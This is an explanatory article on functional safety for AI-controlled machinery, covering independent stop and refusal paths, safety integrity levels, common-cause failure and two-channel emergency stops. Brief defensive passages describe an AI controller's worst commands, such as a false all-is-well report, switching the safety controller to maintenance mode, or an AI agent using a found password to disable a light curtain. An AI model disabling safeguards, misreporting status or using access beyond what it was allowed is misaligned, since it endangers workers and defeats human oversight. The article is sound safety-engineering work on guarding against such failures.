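# Independent stop and refusal functions for AI-controlled machinery

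## Machines, AI controllers and safety functions

An independent stop or refusal function is a part of a machine that can halt it, or reject a command before the machine moves, without relying on the machine's controller. Such functions are much older than machine learning. Examples include a light curtain that cuts power to a press when a hand breaks the beam, and a trip that shuts down a chemical reactor at high pressure. Engineers build them under a discipline called functional safety. Lundteigen (2026) defines it in *Functional Safety* as the safety that active systems achieve in response to hazardous situations, where electrical, electronic or programmable technology is involved.

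A machine-learning model can now control a robot, a vehicle, a crane or a process plant, and carry out tasks without being programmed step by step. It can also fail in ways that nobody listed in advance. The older kind of safety function may still protect people from such a machine, but only under certain conditions. Stating those conditions requires defining some terms.

### A robot arm and its hazards

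A robot arm might be mounted on a factory bench next to a person who packs crates. A supervisor types an instruction to empty the left-hand bin. A language model turns the instruction into a list of steps, such as picking up a casting and putting it in the first crate. A second model, the learned policy, takes each step together with camera images and joint positions and outputs motion commands many times a second. (In machine learning, a policy is a rule that maps sensor readings to actions.) The drives, the power electronics behind each motor, turn those commands into current, which produces torque. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) also distinguishes models for planning from models for control, and includes a third group that does both. It defines a robotic foundation model as a broadly trained model that engineers can adapt to many tasks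 or robots with little extra work.

A bad plan can't hurt anyone while it is only text. An error in any layer has to pass through the drives before it can make the arm hit someone.

Most of the terms for describing this come from IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety. They reappear in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023), the final draft of a technical report that engineers usually call TR 5469. A hazard is a potential source of harm. The arm's moving mass is a hazard even when the room is empty. A hazardous event is an event that may result in harm, such as the arm swinging across the bench while the packer leans over it. In Lundteigen's example of a washing machine, the rotating drum is the hazard, and the hazardous event is the door opening while the drum turns.

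The arm is the equipment under control. The language model, the policy and the ordinary motion software make up its control system, which ISO/IEC treat as separate from the equipment. Safety devices belong to neither, and Lundteigen explains that analysts leave them out when they draw the boundary because only the analysis can establish whether they are needed. For the arm, analysts therefore first work out how it could harm the packer if nothing but its AI controller restrained it.

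A safety function brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, with respect to one specific hazardous event. For example, a light curtain that stops the arm when the packer reaches in does not protect against a casting that the arm has already thrown. The safe state also depends on the hazard. For the hazard of being struck by the arm, the safe state is the arm at standstill, with the brakes on and no torque in the motors. But if the arm is holding a heavy casting with an electromagnet, cutting all the power to stop the arm also drops the casting. A demand is an occasion on which the safety function has to act, here each time the packer reaches in while the arm is moving.

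ISO/IEC give the accepted order of risk reduction as inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. A light, slow arm that cannot break a wrist is better than a strong one with a good stop function. Functional safety belongs to the second step, where guards and protective devices reduce the risk that remains after design.

### Stopping and refusing

The stop path is the whole chain from a trigger (a button, a sensor or a timeout) through some logic to the parts that halt the joints, and it can work without any information about the task. The refusal path checks commands from the AI controller and can block, limit or replace them before the drives act on them. If the controller commands a full-speed swing towards the packer, the refusal path might slow the swing or block it while the arm carries on with the rest of its work.

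Refusing a command is harder to engineer than stopping the machine, because someone has to specify in advance which commands are dangerous and when. Refusing is also not always safer. If a robot arm has pinned a packer's hand against a crate, blocking a command to back away keeps the hand trapped.

Machine-learning researchers use "refusal" differently, to mean a chatbot declining a request. A language model that declines to plan a dangerous task is useful, but the refusal is then part of the system it is meant to check, so any fault in the model can also disable the check.

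The stop and refusal paths, kept separate from the parts that run the task, can together be called the "safety plane". This term is descriptive and does not come from any standard. A certificate will refer to individual safety functions or components instead.

### Random and systematic failures

IEC 61508 sorts failures by cause into random hardware faults and systematic faults, which include software faults, as Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Failures and Failure Classification*. Random failures come from physical processes such as corrosion, fatigue and wear, the examples given in NTNU's *Failures and Failure Analysis*. For instance, the contacts of a relay in one robot arm might weld shut while the identical relay in the next arm lasts another nine years. This is a dangerous failure if it leaves the relay unable to cut the power when the stop function needs it to. Engineers can't predict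 which relay will fail first, but the failure rate across thousands of relays is steady enough to measure and use in calculations. They can also fit a second relay to cover for the first, which works unless a single cause disables both (a common-cause failure).

A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation will remove it. Suppose a programmer enters a protective distance of 200 millimetres where the analysis called for 2,000. Every arm with that program has the error from its first day, and so does a second channel running the same program.

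An AI model's errors are systematic in this way because every arm with the same policy has the same numerical weights. If the policy treats a grey glove on a grey bench as empty space, it will tend to do so in every factory with the same glove, bench and light. Correcting the error requires a change to the model, its training data or the design around it, and replacing the computer does not help. The computer can still break down at random, like any other.

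A learned model's failures depend on its design and its inputs, even though they often appear random. Language models commonly pick words at random according to a set of probabilities, but those probabilities are part of the design and are the same in every copy. A policy that misjudges one image in ten thousand also seems to have a failure rate like a relay's, but that rate depends on the images as well as the policy. Moving the arm under a skylight may change the rate even with every component unchanged. A relay's failure rate also depends on heat and load, but a manufacturer can list those conditions and test against them, whereas nobody has a full list for a camera in a busy workshop.

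So a measured error rate for the policy cannot simply replace a hardware failure rate. In the draft third edition of the standard's part on definitions, IEC (2025) accepts that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". Instead, it allows a designer who has met all the standard's requirements, including those for avoiding and controlling systematic faults, to claim that the function meets its target figure.

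Learned functions mostly cannot qualify by this procedure. According to Lundteigen, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not permit AI in safety functions. One reason is that the procedure requires a correct specification, and a learned function is specified only implicitly, by its training data. Another is that reviewers cannot review a network's weights as they would review code, and the network is neither simple nor transparent enough for anyone to verify it fully. ISO/IEC add that a model that keeps learning after testing moves away from the behaviour that was tested.

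Lundteigen recounts that in the 1980s many engineers doubted that programmable controllers belonged in safety systems, because relay logic was easier to understand and verify, software faults could stay hidden for years, and programs were too easy to alter. The work to settle the question led to IEC 61508, first published in 1998, and certified programmable safety controllers are now ordinary products. That is some reason to think that learned functions will also be accepted in safety systems, but the parallel is not close, because reviewers can check a controller's program against a written specification.

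### How dependable a safety function must be

The more risk a safety function has to reduce, the more dependable it must be. IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 up to SIL 4. A level applies to a single safety function, not to a whole machine, so the term "SIL 2 robot" is strictly speaking meaningless.

Engineers quantify each level with a measure that depends on how often demands occur. If demands average less than one a year, the measure is the average probability of failure on demand (PFD). If they average one a year or more, or if the function works continuously as part of normal operation, it is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH). Machinery designers also use a second scale, the performance level (PL), which runs from a to e in the standard ISO 13849. The table shows the SIL bands that Lundteigen gives next to the PL bands from ReeR Safety's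 *ISO 13849-1,2 Safety of Machinery*. Each band includes its lower limit but not its upper one.

| SIL | PFD (low demand) | PFH (high or continuous demand) | PL with the same PFH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | none |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | c up to 3 × 10⁻⁶, b above it |
| none | – | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a |

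In Lundteigen's low-demand example, a function with a PFD of 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 band, fails at most once in 200 demands. The frequency of hazardous events is the demand rate multiplied by the PFD, so with one demand a year, a hazardous event occurs about once in 200 years. By the same formula, an AI controller can make a plant more dangerous without any change to its safety function. If the reactor's pressure reached the trip point once in ten years under human operators, the frequency of the hazardous event was once in 2,000 years. If a new AI controller lets the pressure climb that high almost every year, the frequency with the same trip rises to about once in 200 years.

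The arm is a high-demand case because the packer reaches in many times a shift. A PFH of 10⁻⁶, the upper edge of SIL 2 and PL d, means one dangerous failure in about 114 years of continuous running. At that rate of use, a manufacturer with a thousand arms in the field should expect nearly nine dangerous failures a year, although a failure of the stop function injures someone only if a demand occurs before anyone repairs it.

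The two scales exist side by side because ISO 13849 was already in wide use when IEC 62061, the machinery standard that follows IEC 61508 more closely, introduced its SILs. Designers may choose either. An equal PFH is not enough on its own, because both scales also set requirements for how the designer achieves it. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that the PL framework covers the circuit's structure, the mean time to dangerous failure, how many faults the diagnostics catch, and common-cause failure. A higher SIL likewise brings stricter rules for hardware, software, tools and procedures. These rules are the main defence against systematic faults, which the calculated PFH largely leaves out.

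The IEC also allows no failure target below 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single safety-related system. Some industries rule out SIL 4 as unrealistic, but railway signalling depends on it.

### Where AI meets the safety function

In the scope clause of TR 5469, ISO/IEC distinguish three relations between AI and safety functions, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), the published version, keeps them unchanged:

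- AI works inside the safety function. A neural network finds the packer's hand in a camera image and triggers the stop.
- A conventional safety function guards equipment that an AI controls. A light curtain and a safety relay stop the arm, whatever the policy has commanded.
- AI serves as a design tool. An engineer has a language model draft the safety program, and the model plays no part once the arm is running.

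A project can use AI both to design a safety function and within the function itself. In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model translates written safety regulations into executable checks at the design stage. These checks then run alongside AI perception on two redundant processor boards, so AI is also part of the function. The paper describes a path towards PL d for the prototype, which has not yet been certified to that level.

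Standards for AI inside safety functions are being developed. Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508's first part closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). BSI, the British standards body, describes a draft that covers one class of AI software directly and a second class only in combination with extra requirements from a companion specification, TS 22440. The first part of TS 22440 will turn the three relations into requirements, judging by the project entry for *Artificial intelligence* at DIN, the German standards body.

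This section is mainly about conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. Their attraction is that they contain no learned model, which would be difficult to verify. A light curtain's failure rate is the same whether a person, a fixed program or a language model commands the robot arm, as long as the curtain and its logic do not depend on the model. However, a conventional function protects only against hazardous events that someone has identified, and an AI controller can produce motions that the analysts did not think of. It can also stop the machine unnecessarily. Kube and colleagues note complaints from industry that overcautious stops reduce productivity, and this is a good part of why people want AI inside the function.

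Machine builders who use a robotic foundation model can currently expect it to come with very little safety engineering. Kube and colleagues, who work at Siemens and the University of Wuppertal, scored 324 models capable of handling objects against 149 criteria for industrial use. Eighteen of the criteria concern safety and compliance, including tested alignment with industrial standards, safety rules that retraining cannot bypass, and rejection of dangerous orders such as grabbing a knife and throwing it. Only eleven models (3.4%) met any of the eighteen, and the average model met 0.3% of them. Gemini Robotics 1.5, the best model overall, met 12% of the 149 criteria but only one of the safety criteria. Sirius-Fleet, the best on safety, met four. The criterion of continuous safety checks during motion, with an immediate stop or slowdown when a risk arises, came up in some form in 81% of the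 papers, but only one model met it.

The language model GPT-5.1 judged each paper on one criterion at a time and was instructed to mark anything unclear as unmet, so these figures are cautious. When the researchers compared it with a human expert on three papers, it missed 22.6% of the criteria the expert accepted and wrongly passed 1.9% of those the expert rejected. The comparison offers little evidence about safety, because the expert found only one safety criterion fulfilled across the three papers. Still, even if GPT-5.1 missed half the models that deserved credit, about 300 of the 324 would deserve none. A larger limitation is that the survey scored publications, not installed machines, and a laboratory's robot arm may well have had a certified emergency stop that the paper didn't mention.

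## What independence means and how it is measured

A certified emergency stop protects people from an AI-controlled arm only if it still works when the AI controller has gone wrong. Independence means that no single fault, error or attack in the AI controller or the network can also disable the safety function. Complete independence is rare, because the controller and the stop path are usually in the same room, on the same mains supply and from the same company. Engineers list what the two share, remove what they can and estimate how much the rest matters.

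A common-cause failure needs a cause and a coupling factor, which allows that cause to affect several components (Bao, Zhang et al., *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures*, 2022). When a cabinet overheats, heat is the cause, and the cabinet is the coupling factor for everything inside it. The paper's other coupling factors include design, installation, maintenance and procedures.

### What a stop path can share with the AI controller

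A power cut is usually harmless to the packer at the bench, because springs press the arm's brakes on when the current stops. A faulty power supply that puts out too high a voltage is more dangerous, because it can make the AI computer send corrupted commands to the drives and also burn out the stop path's output transistors so that they stay switched on. A shared clock can cause a similar failure without damaging the electronics. If the AI computer and a watchdog (a timer that halts the arm if the computer stops reporting) both count time from one oscillator and it fails, the computer freezes with its last motion command still in force, and the watchdog stops counting and never halts the arm.

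If one processor runs both the policy and the stop program, an endless loop in the policy can take up all the processor's time, so the stop program never runs and the arm keeps moving. Wen and Tan (2026), in *An ISO 13849 compatible Emergency Stop System*, point out that when safety and other functions share hardware, the standard requires proof that the other functions cannot block or delay the safety response. If the two programs share memory, a programming error in the policy's software can overwrite both a joint position and the protective distance stored next to it, which the stop program uses. The arm then swings too far, and the stop program no longer counts the packer as too close.

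If the policy and the stop path use the same camera, they share its blind spots, so grease on the lens can keep both from detecting a worker's hand. If they share a network, a failed switch can delay the stop message while the drives keep executing the last motion command. Safety devices can detect missing messages, but that helps only if the drives then stop automatically.

Remote access can link the two paths even when they share no hardware. One faulty update package can install a worse policy and a wrong stop parameter on every arm in a fleet. If one password opens both the AI computer and the safety controller, an attacker who steals it, or an AI agent that finds it in a configuration file, can switch off the light curtain and then command full speed.

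People are also a coupling factor. A team that assumes the arm reaches 1.2 metres, when the gripper extends its reach to 1.5, will make the policy's keep-out zone too small and mount the light curtain too close. Separate teams can still share an assumption. If they all think people approach the bench from the front, the policy won't account for a cleaner approaching from behind, and the light curtain won't cover that side.

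Separate hardware prevents the controller and the stop function from sharing a failure in power, clock, processor or memory, but it doesn't protect against a shared password or the same mistake about the arm's reach in both systems. Self-tests won't detect either problem, because every component is working as designed.

### The worst command and a dead network

An evaluator can find most of these dependencies by asking whether the machine still reaches its safe state when the model sends its worst possible command and the network is down.

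The controller's wiring and access rights determine the worst command it can send, which may be much worse than anything it did in trials. It could be a command to move towards the packer at full torque, a flood of messages, a false report that all is well, or an instruction to put the safety controller into maintenance mode. A remote supervisor's stop button does not work when the network is down.

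Several common designs do not provide an independent stop. An emergency stop button that is only an input to the AI computer depends on the software it is supposed to override. A stop command from a cloud service will not arrive if the network connection is down. A speed check that relies on the policy's own estimate of the arm's speed can allow a dangerous command if the estimate is wrong. A light curtain wired to a safety relay that removes torque from the motors does provide an independent stop, as long as the AI computer cannot change the relay's settings and the brakes can hold the arm.

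An engineer can check a wiring diagram for independence before anyone builds the machine. The check won't reveal a mistaken assumption that everyone shares, such as that a cleaner never approaches from behind. It also doesn't show how often the stop path will fail because of its own faults, which has to be calculated.

### Two channels and the shared fraction β

The usual defence against random failures is a second channel. Two relays can sit in series in the arm's power circuit, for example, so that either one can stop it. Let λ be the rate, per hour, of dangerous failures in one channel that its diagnostics miss, and let T be the number of hours between proof tests, which reveal such failures. A fraction β of the failures come from shared causes and disable both channels together. The average frequency of dangerous failures of the pair is then approximately

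PFH ≈ (1 − β)²λ²T + βλ

The first term covers separate failures. One of the two channels fails alone at a rate of 2(1 − β)λ. Nobody notices until the next test, T/2 hours later on average, because the other channel still stops the arm. The chance that the other channel also fails in that time is about (1 − β)λT/2, and multiplying the two expressions gives (1 − β)²λ²T. The second term, βλ, is the rate of shared failures, which disable both channels at once.

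Analog Devices' *When Two Isn't Better Than One* explains the longer formula in IEC 61508-6, which also includes repair times and the failures that diagnostics detect. Leaving those out gives the short version. For λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour and yearly tests (T = 8,760 hours), the results are:

| β | Separate failures, per hour | Shared failures, per hour | PFH | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
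| 0 | 8.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 8.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 114 times |
| 0.02 | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 35 times |
| 0.1 | 7.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.07 × 10⁻⁷ | 9 times |
| 0.57 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.7 times |

According to Analog Devices, ISO 13849-1 assumes that β, the fraction of a channel's dangerous failures that also affect the other channel, is 0.02. Even at that value, shared causes account for 70% of the pair's dangerous failures. At a β of 0.1 they account for 93%, and the probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH) moves from the SIL 3 band into the SIL 2 band. At 0.57, the second channel adds very little protection.

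More frequent testing reduces only the first term. With β at 0.02 and no test for twenty years, the same pair has a PFH of about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Yearly tests lower it to 2.8 × 10⁻⁸, but even daily tests cannot bring it below 2 × 10⁻⁸. Shared causes also matter more as the parts become more reliable, because the first term shrinks with the square of λ and the second only in proportion to it. Analog Devices calculates that, for a pair untested for twenty years, shared causes dominate when λ is below about 10⁻⁷ per hour if β is 0.02, and below about 6 × 10⁻⁷ if β is 0.1.

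The formula has no term for systematic failures. This is a serious gap for software, because two copies of a program contain the same errors.

### Estimating β for software

Shared failures are too rare for most designers to measure β directly, so they estimate it from a checklist. Bao and colleagues, from Idaho National Laboratory, the reactor company TerraPower and two universities, did this for a digital shutdown system for a nuclear reactor, modelled on the Korean APR-1400 design. Eight processors, two in each of four divisions, check plant measurements and send trip signals. They run the same software and differ only in where they are installed.

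The checklist comes from R. A. Humphreys and the company Rolls-Royce and Associates. Analysts grade a design on eight criteria: redundancy and diversity, separation, how well people understand the design, analysis, the interface with operators, safety culture, control, and tests. Each grade, from A (worst) to E (best), carries penalty points, and β is their total divided by a fixed number. A hardware design graded A on every criterion gets a β of 0.3.

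Bao and colleagues thought this scale unsuitable for redundant units with identical software, so they changed it to let β range from 0.001 to 0.999 and gave more weight to diversity and to the ways people introduce faults. For the two processors within one division, β was 0.123 for hardware and 0.568 for software. Failures that disable all eight processors added 0.045 for hardware and 0.429 for software. In total, about 17% of a processor's hardware failures and 99.7% of its software failures are shared with at least one other processor.

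The software score is the sum of the points for eight grades. The worst grade for redundancy and diversity adds 23,976 points, a poor grade for separation adds 10,112, and the worst grade for understanding adds 7,992. The other five grades add only 838 in total. The sum is 42,918, and dividing by 100,000 gives a β of 0.429. With the best grade for redundancy and diversity instead of the worst, β would fall to 0.19.

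These figures are structured judgements, and the software ones are not based on failure data. The researchers also expected shared failures to be a large part of the total before they rescaled the table, so a high β was partly built in. The exact value of 0.568 therefore deserves little trust. But when every unit runs the same program, it is hard to avoid the conclusion that most software failures are shared. In their model, only a difference in inputs between divisions can make the units behave differently. The same would be true of two copies of a learned policy that received images of the packer from different cameras.

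The study also calculated that shared software failures hardly affect the shutdown system as a whole, which fails with a probability of 1.27 × 10⁻⁶. It attributes this to the system's redundancy and reliable components. Redundancy cannot fully explain the result, because the study puts the probability of a software failure in all eight processors at 8 × 10⁻⁵, over sixty times higher than that of the whole system failing. The model must include another way to shut the reactor down, and operators can drop the control rods by hand. More than 95% of the remaining risk comes from a mechanical common-cause failure that stops the rods from dropping. The rods are the one part that every shutdown signal depends on, much as every stop signal for the robot arm may depend on the same brakes.

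### What independence buys

A failed safety function does no harm until a demand occurs, as Lundteigen and Rausand note in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*. Suppose a safety function fails dangerously at a rate of λ a year, a test every T years finds and repairs any failure, and demands arrive at random, D times a year. The accident rate is then approximately

λ[1 − (1 − e^(−DT))/(DT)]

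The expression in square brackets is the probability that at least one demand arrives between a failure and the next test, assuming the failure is equally likely at any moment in the interval between tests. The formula also assumes that two failures in one interval are rare enough to ignore, and that someone repairs the function after an accident.

With λ = 0.00876 a year, which is the 10⁻⁶ per hour of the single channel above, and with yearly tests, the results are:

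| Demands a year | Accidents a year without the safety function | Accidents a year with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0004 | about 240 times |
| 1 | 1 | 0.003 | about 310 times |
| 52 | 52 | 0.0086 | about 6,000 times |

An AI controller that makes a dangerous error every week places 520 times as many demands on the safety function as one that errs once in ten years, but causes only about 20 times as many accidents. Each accident requires a new failure of the safety function, so however often the AI errs, the accident rate cannot exceed the safety function's failure rate, λ, which here is one failure in 114 years.

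NTNU and SINTEF give the two simpler rules that engineers normally use, both of which are limiting cases of the formula. At low demand, the accident rate is estimated as the demand rate multiplied by the PFD, and at high demand as the PFH. The low-demand rule works well for 0.1 demands a year, but for 52 it gives 0.23 accidents a year, about 27 times too many, because it counts one undiscovered failure as if it could cause an accident week after week. *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems* calls the standard's distinction between low and high demand somewhat arbitrary. *An Exact Formula for the Hazardous Event Frequency* derives a single, more rigorous expression for low, medium and high demand.

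The ceiling is especially useful with an AI controller because nobody knows D in advance, and a designer who makes λ itself low enough does not need to predict it. exida's *The Unverifiable Demand Rate* warns that process plants cannot check the predicted demand rate before they start up, and that the hazard rate can exceed the tolerable limit if real demands are more frequent than predicted. Prediction is even harder with a new policy, or an old one in a new factory.

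That only works if λ stays the same when D rises. It may not for relays and other switching parts, because they wear out with use. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2024), which contains the standard IEC 62061, relates the time to dangerous failure of such parts to how often they operate. An AI controller that trips the stop ten times as often as planned can wear out the relay about ten times as fast.

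The ceiling also fails to hold if the controller and the safety function share a cause of failure. IEC 61508-5 illustrates such failures between the control system and the safety system. Suppose that one in a thousand of the AI's dangerous errors also disables the stop, perhaps because a memory fault corrupts both programs. With 52 errors a year, that alone adds 0.052 accidents a year, six times the ceiling. To keep the added accident rate below λ, fewer than one error in about 5,900 could disable the stop. Such a small fraction is very hard to demonstrate by testing, so designers try to remove shared causes altogether.

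Finally, the formula applies only to hazards that the safety function was specified to detect. For castings thrown over the light curtain, the accident rate is the rate at which the arm throws them at someone. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, points out that even a safety function that never failed would leave some risk, because it could not deal with every hazardous situation. Fowler criticises safety assessments in rail and aviation for concentrating on how reliable safety systems are and neglecting how much risk they can remove when they work. It is easy to make the same mistake with a highly reliable stop button when the machine moves too fast for anyone to press the button in time.

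### How much credit an ordinary controller can have

A designer could instead try to lower D by arguing that the AI controller seldom makes a dangerous error, but IEC 61508 limits this argument. If a designer claims a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour (one failure in about 11.4 years of continuous running) for a function of the control system, the standard treats the control system as safety-related. Fowler explains that it must then meet all the requirements for the corresponding SIL.

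The rule uses this number because SIL 1 starts just below it. Without the rule, a manufacturer could claim the performance of a SIL 1 safety function for an ordinary controller without doing any of the work that SIL 1 requires.

If a policy runs for a million hours under constant conditions without a dangerous swing, that is evidence, at 95% confidence, that the rate of such swings is below about 3 × 10⁻⁶ an hour. The designer still may not claim a rate below 10⁻⁵ an hour unless the whole controller meets the standard. According to Lundteigen, the 2010 edition does not permit AI in safety functions, so a controller that uses a learned policy can hardly meet it.

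Even the permitted rate of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour needs supporting evidence. Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System* summarises the conditions for leaving a control system outside the safety-related class. The designer has to allow for a dangerous failure rate above 10⁻⁵ an hour, show that the controller achieves the rate allowed for, identify all its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes, and keep it separate from the safety system. Identifying all these failure modes is difficult for a learned policy because its errors depend on its inputs.

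For a single-channel stop tested yearly, the accident formula gives one accident in about 2,700 years if dangerous errors are as rare as 10⁻⁵ an hour, but one in about 116 years if they happen every week. A cautious designer would therefore not rely on the policy behaving well, and would check whether 116 years is acceptable given how badly the arm could hurt someone and how many arms there will be.

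Similarly, Fowler writes that if designers cannot show that the safety systems protecting against one hazard are independent of each other, all of them need the highest SIL that any of them needs.

### Two channels on one chip

The stop function used to be kept separate from the controller by putting it on different hardware. In a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology with the Volvo Group, Wen and Tan describe a trend towards moving vehicle safety functions from separate safety controllers to the high-performance computers that run the vehicle's other functions. They built a two-channel emergency stop for autonomous vehicles in places such as ports and mines, with both channels on a single chip.

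Channel A runs on a real-time processor core. Channel B runs on a second processor built from the chip's programmable logic, circuits that a designer can configure after manufacture. The channels have different processor designs, separate memories and different code, and each reads its own contacts on the stop button. Every five milliseconds they exchange 32-bit messages containing their current state, a sequence number and a checksum. If they disagree for 30 milliseconds, they enter a fault state.

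ISO 13849-1 uses a checklist of measures against common-cause failure, with a minimum score of 65 points, and does not require designers to calculate β for such a system. Wen and Tan gave their design 80 points: 15 for separation, 20 for diversity, 15 for monitoring voltage and temperature, 5 for analysis and 25 for protection against electromagnetic interference. The 25 points are for measures intended for a future product, and Wen and Tan did not test the prototype for interference. Without those points, the design would score 55, which is below the minimum.

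Interference is a serious concern when both processors are on one chip, because a pulse strong enough to upset one may well upset the other a few millimetres away. Comparing the channels does not help in that case. Wen and Tan acknowledge that a disturbance in the shared power supply, a common input fault or a design error that affects both channels identically produces no disagreement to detect. In their tests, they disconnected single inputs and set fault flags in software. Each of these faults affects only one channel, so the tests show that the cross-check works but provide little evidence about β.

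Random hardware failures are estimated at about 61 per billion hours for channel B and 1 for channel A. Either rate is low enough for the PFH band of PL e without a second channel, although ISO 13849-1 credits a single channel with at most 100 years between dangerous failures. The second channel is therefore mainly useful against faults that the estimates leave out, such as a bug in one channel's code.

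The established rules for two channels on one chip are stricter than a points score. IFA's *Safety microcontrollers growing in popularity* (2012), from the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists the main ones in Annex E of IEC 61508-2:

- physically separate blocks on the silicon, with a minimum distance between them;
- measures against interference through the power supply, such as a dedicated supply for each block;
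- symmetrical power conductors and interfaces that do not cross;
- diagnostics in each channel that catch at least 60% of dangerous failures and respond to overheating from chip defects.

IFA says that safety engineers rule out the technique where risks are particularly high, even with these measures. The annex sets an upper limit of 0.25 for β on one chip. At that limit, with λ at 10⁻⁶ per hour and yearly tests, the PFH is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, so the second channel may reduce the PFH of a single channel by a factor of only four.

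It is also unclear how far these rules apply to the Chalmers design. According to eeNews Europe's *Functional safety for integrated circuits*, the annex deals with identical digital channels and gives no guidance for diverse ones, although designers can sometimes adapt it. The machinery standard IEC 62061 does not provide that guidance either, because IEC leaves the design of systems on a chip to IEC 61508.

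One chip can thus usefully separate two programs, two memories and two processors. It gives much less protection against heat, electrical disturbance and physical damage, so a design team that wants such protection needs a second chip with its own power supply. The Chalmers tests do not cover a chip that also runs the AI. That arrangement would add another dependency, so the designer would have to show that the heaviest AI workload cannot delay the stop.

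Wen and Tan claim PL d for the prototype, but its outputs only light indicator lamps. In the fault state, each channel switches off its stop request and signals only that it is unhealthy. A vehicle builder would have to add an output stage that stops the vehicle on either signal, and that stage could be a single point of failure.

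## The stop path from trigger to actuator

Wen and Tan's prototype ended at indicator lamps, but a complete stop path also removes torque from the motors. Engineers divide the path into detection, evaluation and reaction. For the robot arm on the packing bench, a button or light curtain detects the need to stop. A safety relay or safety controller evaluates the signal and switches off its outputs. Contactors (heavy-duty relays) or the drives themselves then react by cutting off the motors.

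### Detection

An emergency stop button usually has two contacts, each in its own 24-volt circuit. Both contacts stay closed while the arm runs, so current flows through them. Pressing the button opens them, and the loss of current is the signal to stop. A cut wire, a loose terminal or a dead power supply also interrupts the current and stops the arm. If pressing the button switched a current on instead, a cut wire could go unnoticed until someone pressed the button in an emergency and the arm kept moving.

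The remaining dangerous faults keep the current flowing after someone has pressed the button, as a welded contact or a short circuit can. Safety switches therefore have positive opening, so operating the switch forces the contacts apart even if they have welded. Siemens' *Protective Door with Spring-loaded Interlocking with an S7-1500* (2021), a worked example for a machine behind a guard door, allows only such switches.

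If the first contact fails anyway, the second can still trigger the stop. The evaluation unit compares the two contacts, which should open and close almost together. If only one opens, the unit stops the arm and blocks a restart until someone has repaired the fault. Without the comparison, the arm would still stop, but nobody would know that it now depended on a single contact. The unit can detect a stuck contact only when somebody operates the button, which may not happen for months, so factories need to test emergency stop buttons regularly.

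A crushed cable can defeat this arrangement, because the two circuits may then touch. If one contact also sticks closed, it keeps feeding current to both inputs when someone presses the button, so the press goes undetected. Evaluation units commonly guard against this by sending short test pulses down each circuit at different times. A pulse that arrives at the wrong input reveals the short. Wieland Electric rates its example of a one-channel emergency stop at PL c, a two-channel one at PL d, and a two-channel one that also detects such shorts at PL e. For the guard door, Siemens uses two different kinds of switch, one with a separate actuator and one with a lever, to make a common-cause failure less likely.

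A light curtain is a row of parallel light beams between two posts. A laser scanner sweeps one beam across an area and measures the distance to whatever it hits. Both devices keep their output signals on while the monitored area is clear and switch them off when something enters it, so a cut signal wire has the same effect as a hand entering the area.

A safeguard triggers a protective stop automatically. An emergency stop needs a person to notice the danger, decide to act and reach the button, which can easily take a second or more, long enough for an arm moving at one metre per second to travel a metre. Designers therefore rely on the protective stop to reduce the risk and add the emergency stop as a supplement, as *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* does for its work cell. The emergency stop is still useful for events that no sensor covers, such as a casting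 slipping in the gripper, and the law has separate requirements for it.

### Evaluation and reaction

A safety relay is a small box with fixed logic. The one in Siemens' *Emergency stop with monitored start in Category 4 according to EN 954-1* (2005) connects a two-contact button to two contactors and allows a restart only if both button contacts are closed and both contactors are open.

A safety controller does the same job with a program, which is more practical when a machine has several doors, curtains and buttons. In the guard-door example, Siemens runs an ordinary program and a safety program on one certified processor. The ordinary program reads the start and stop buttons and produces a switch-on signal. Only the safety program can set the outputs that power the machine, and it does so if the door is closed and locked, no fault is pending, and the switch-on signal has just changed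 from off to on. A signal stuck on therefore cannot restart the machine when someone closes the door.

The outputs hold two contactors closed, with their main contacts in series in the motor supply. When the outputs switch off, springs open both contactors. If one has welded shut, the other still cuts the power. Each contactor also has an auxiliary contact built so that it cannot close while the main contacts are closed. The controller reads these auxiliary contacts and detects a weld at the next switching operation, when one of them fails to change state. It then blocks the restart.

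Many modern drives can remove a motor's torque without contactors, using a function called safe torque off (STO). A drive turns the motor by switching power transistors on and off thousands of times a second in a precise pattern, which creates a rotating magnetic field. In SEW-Eurodrive's *STO safety concept*, the safety relay interrupts a two-pole 24-volt signal to the drive, and two internal channels then block the switching pulses. A motor of this type cannot keep turning without the pulses, so most transistor faults also stop it. At worst, two shorted transistors can jerk some motors through part of a turn.

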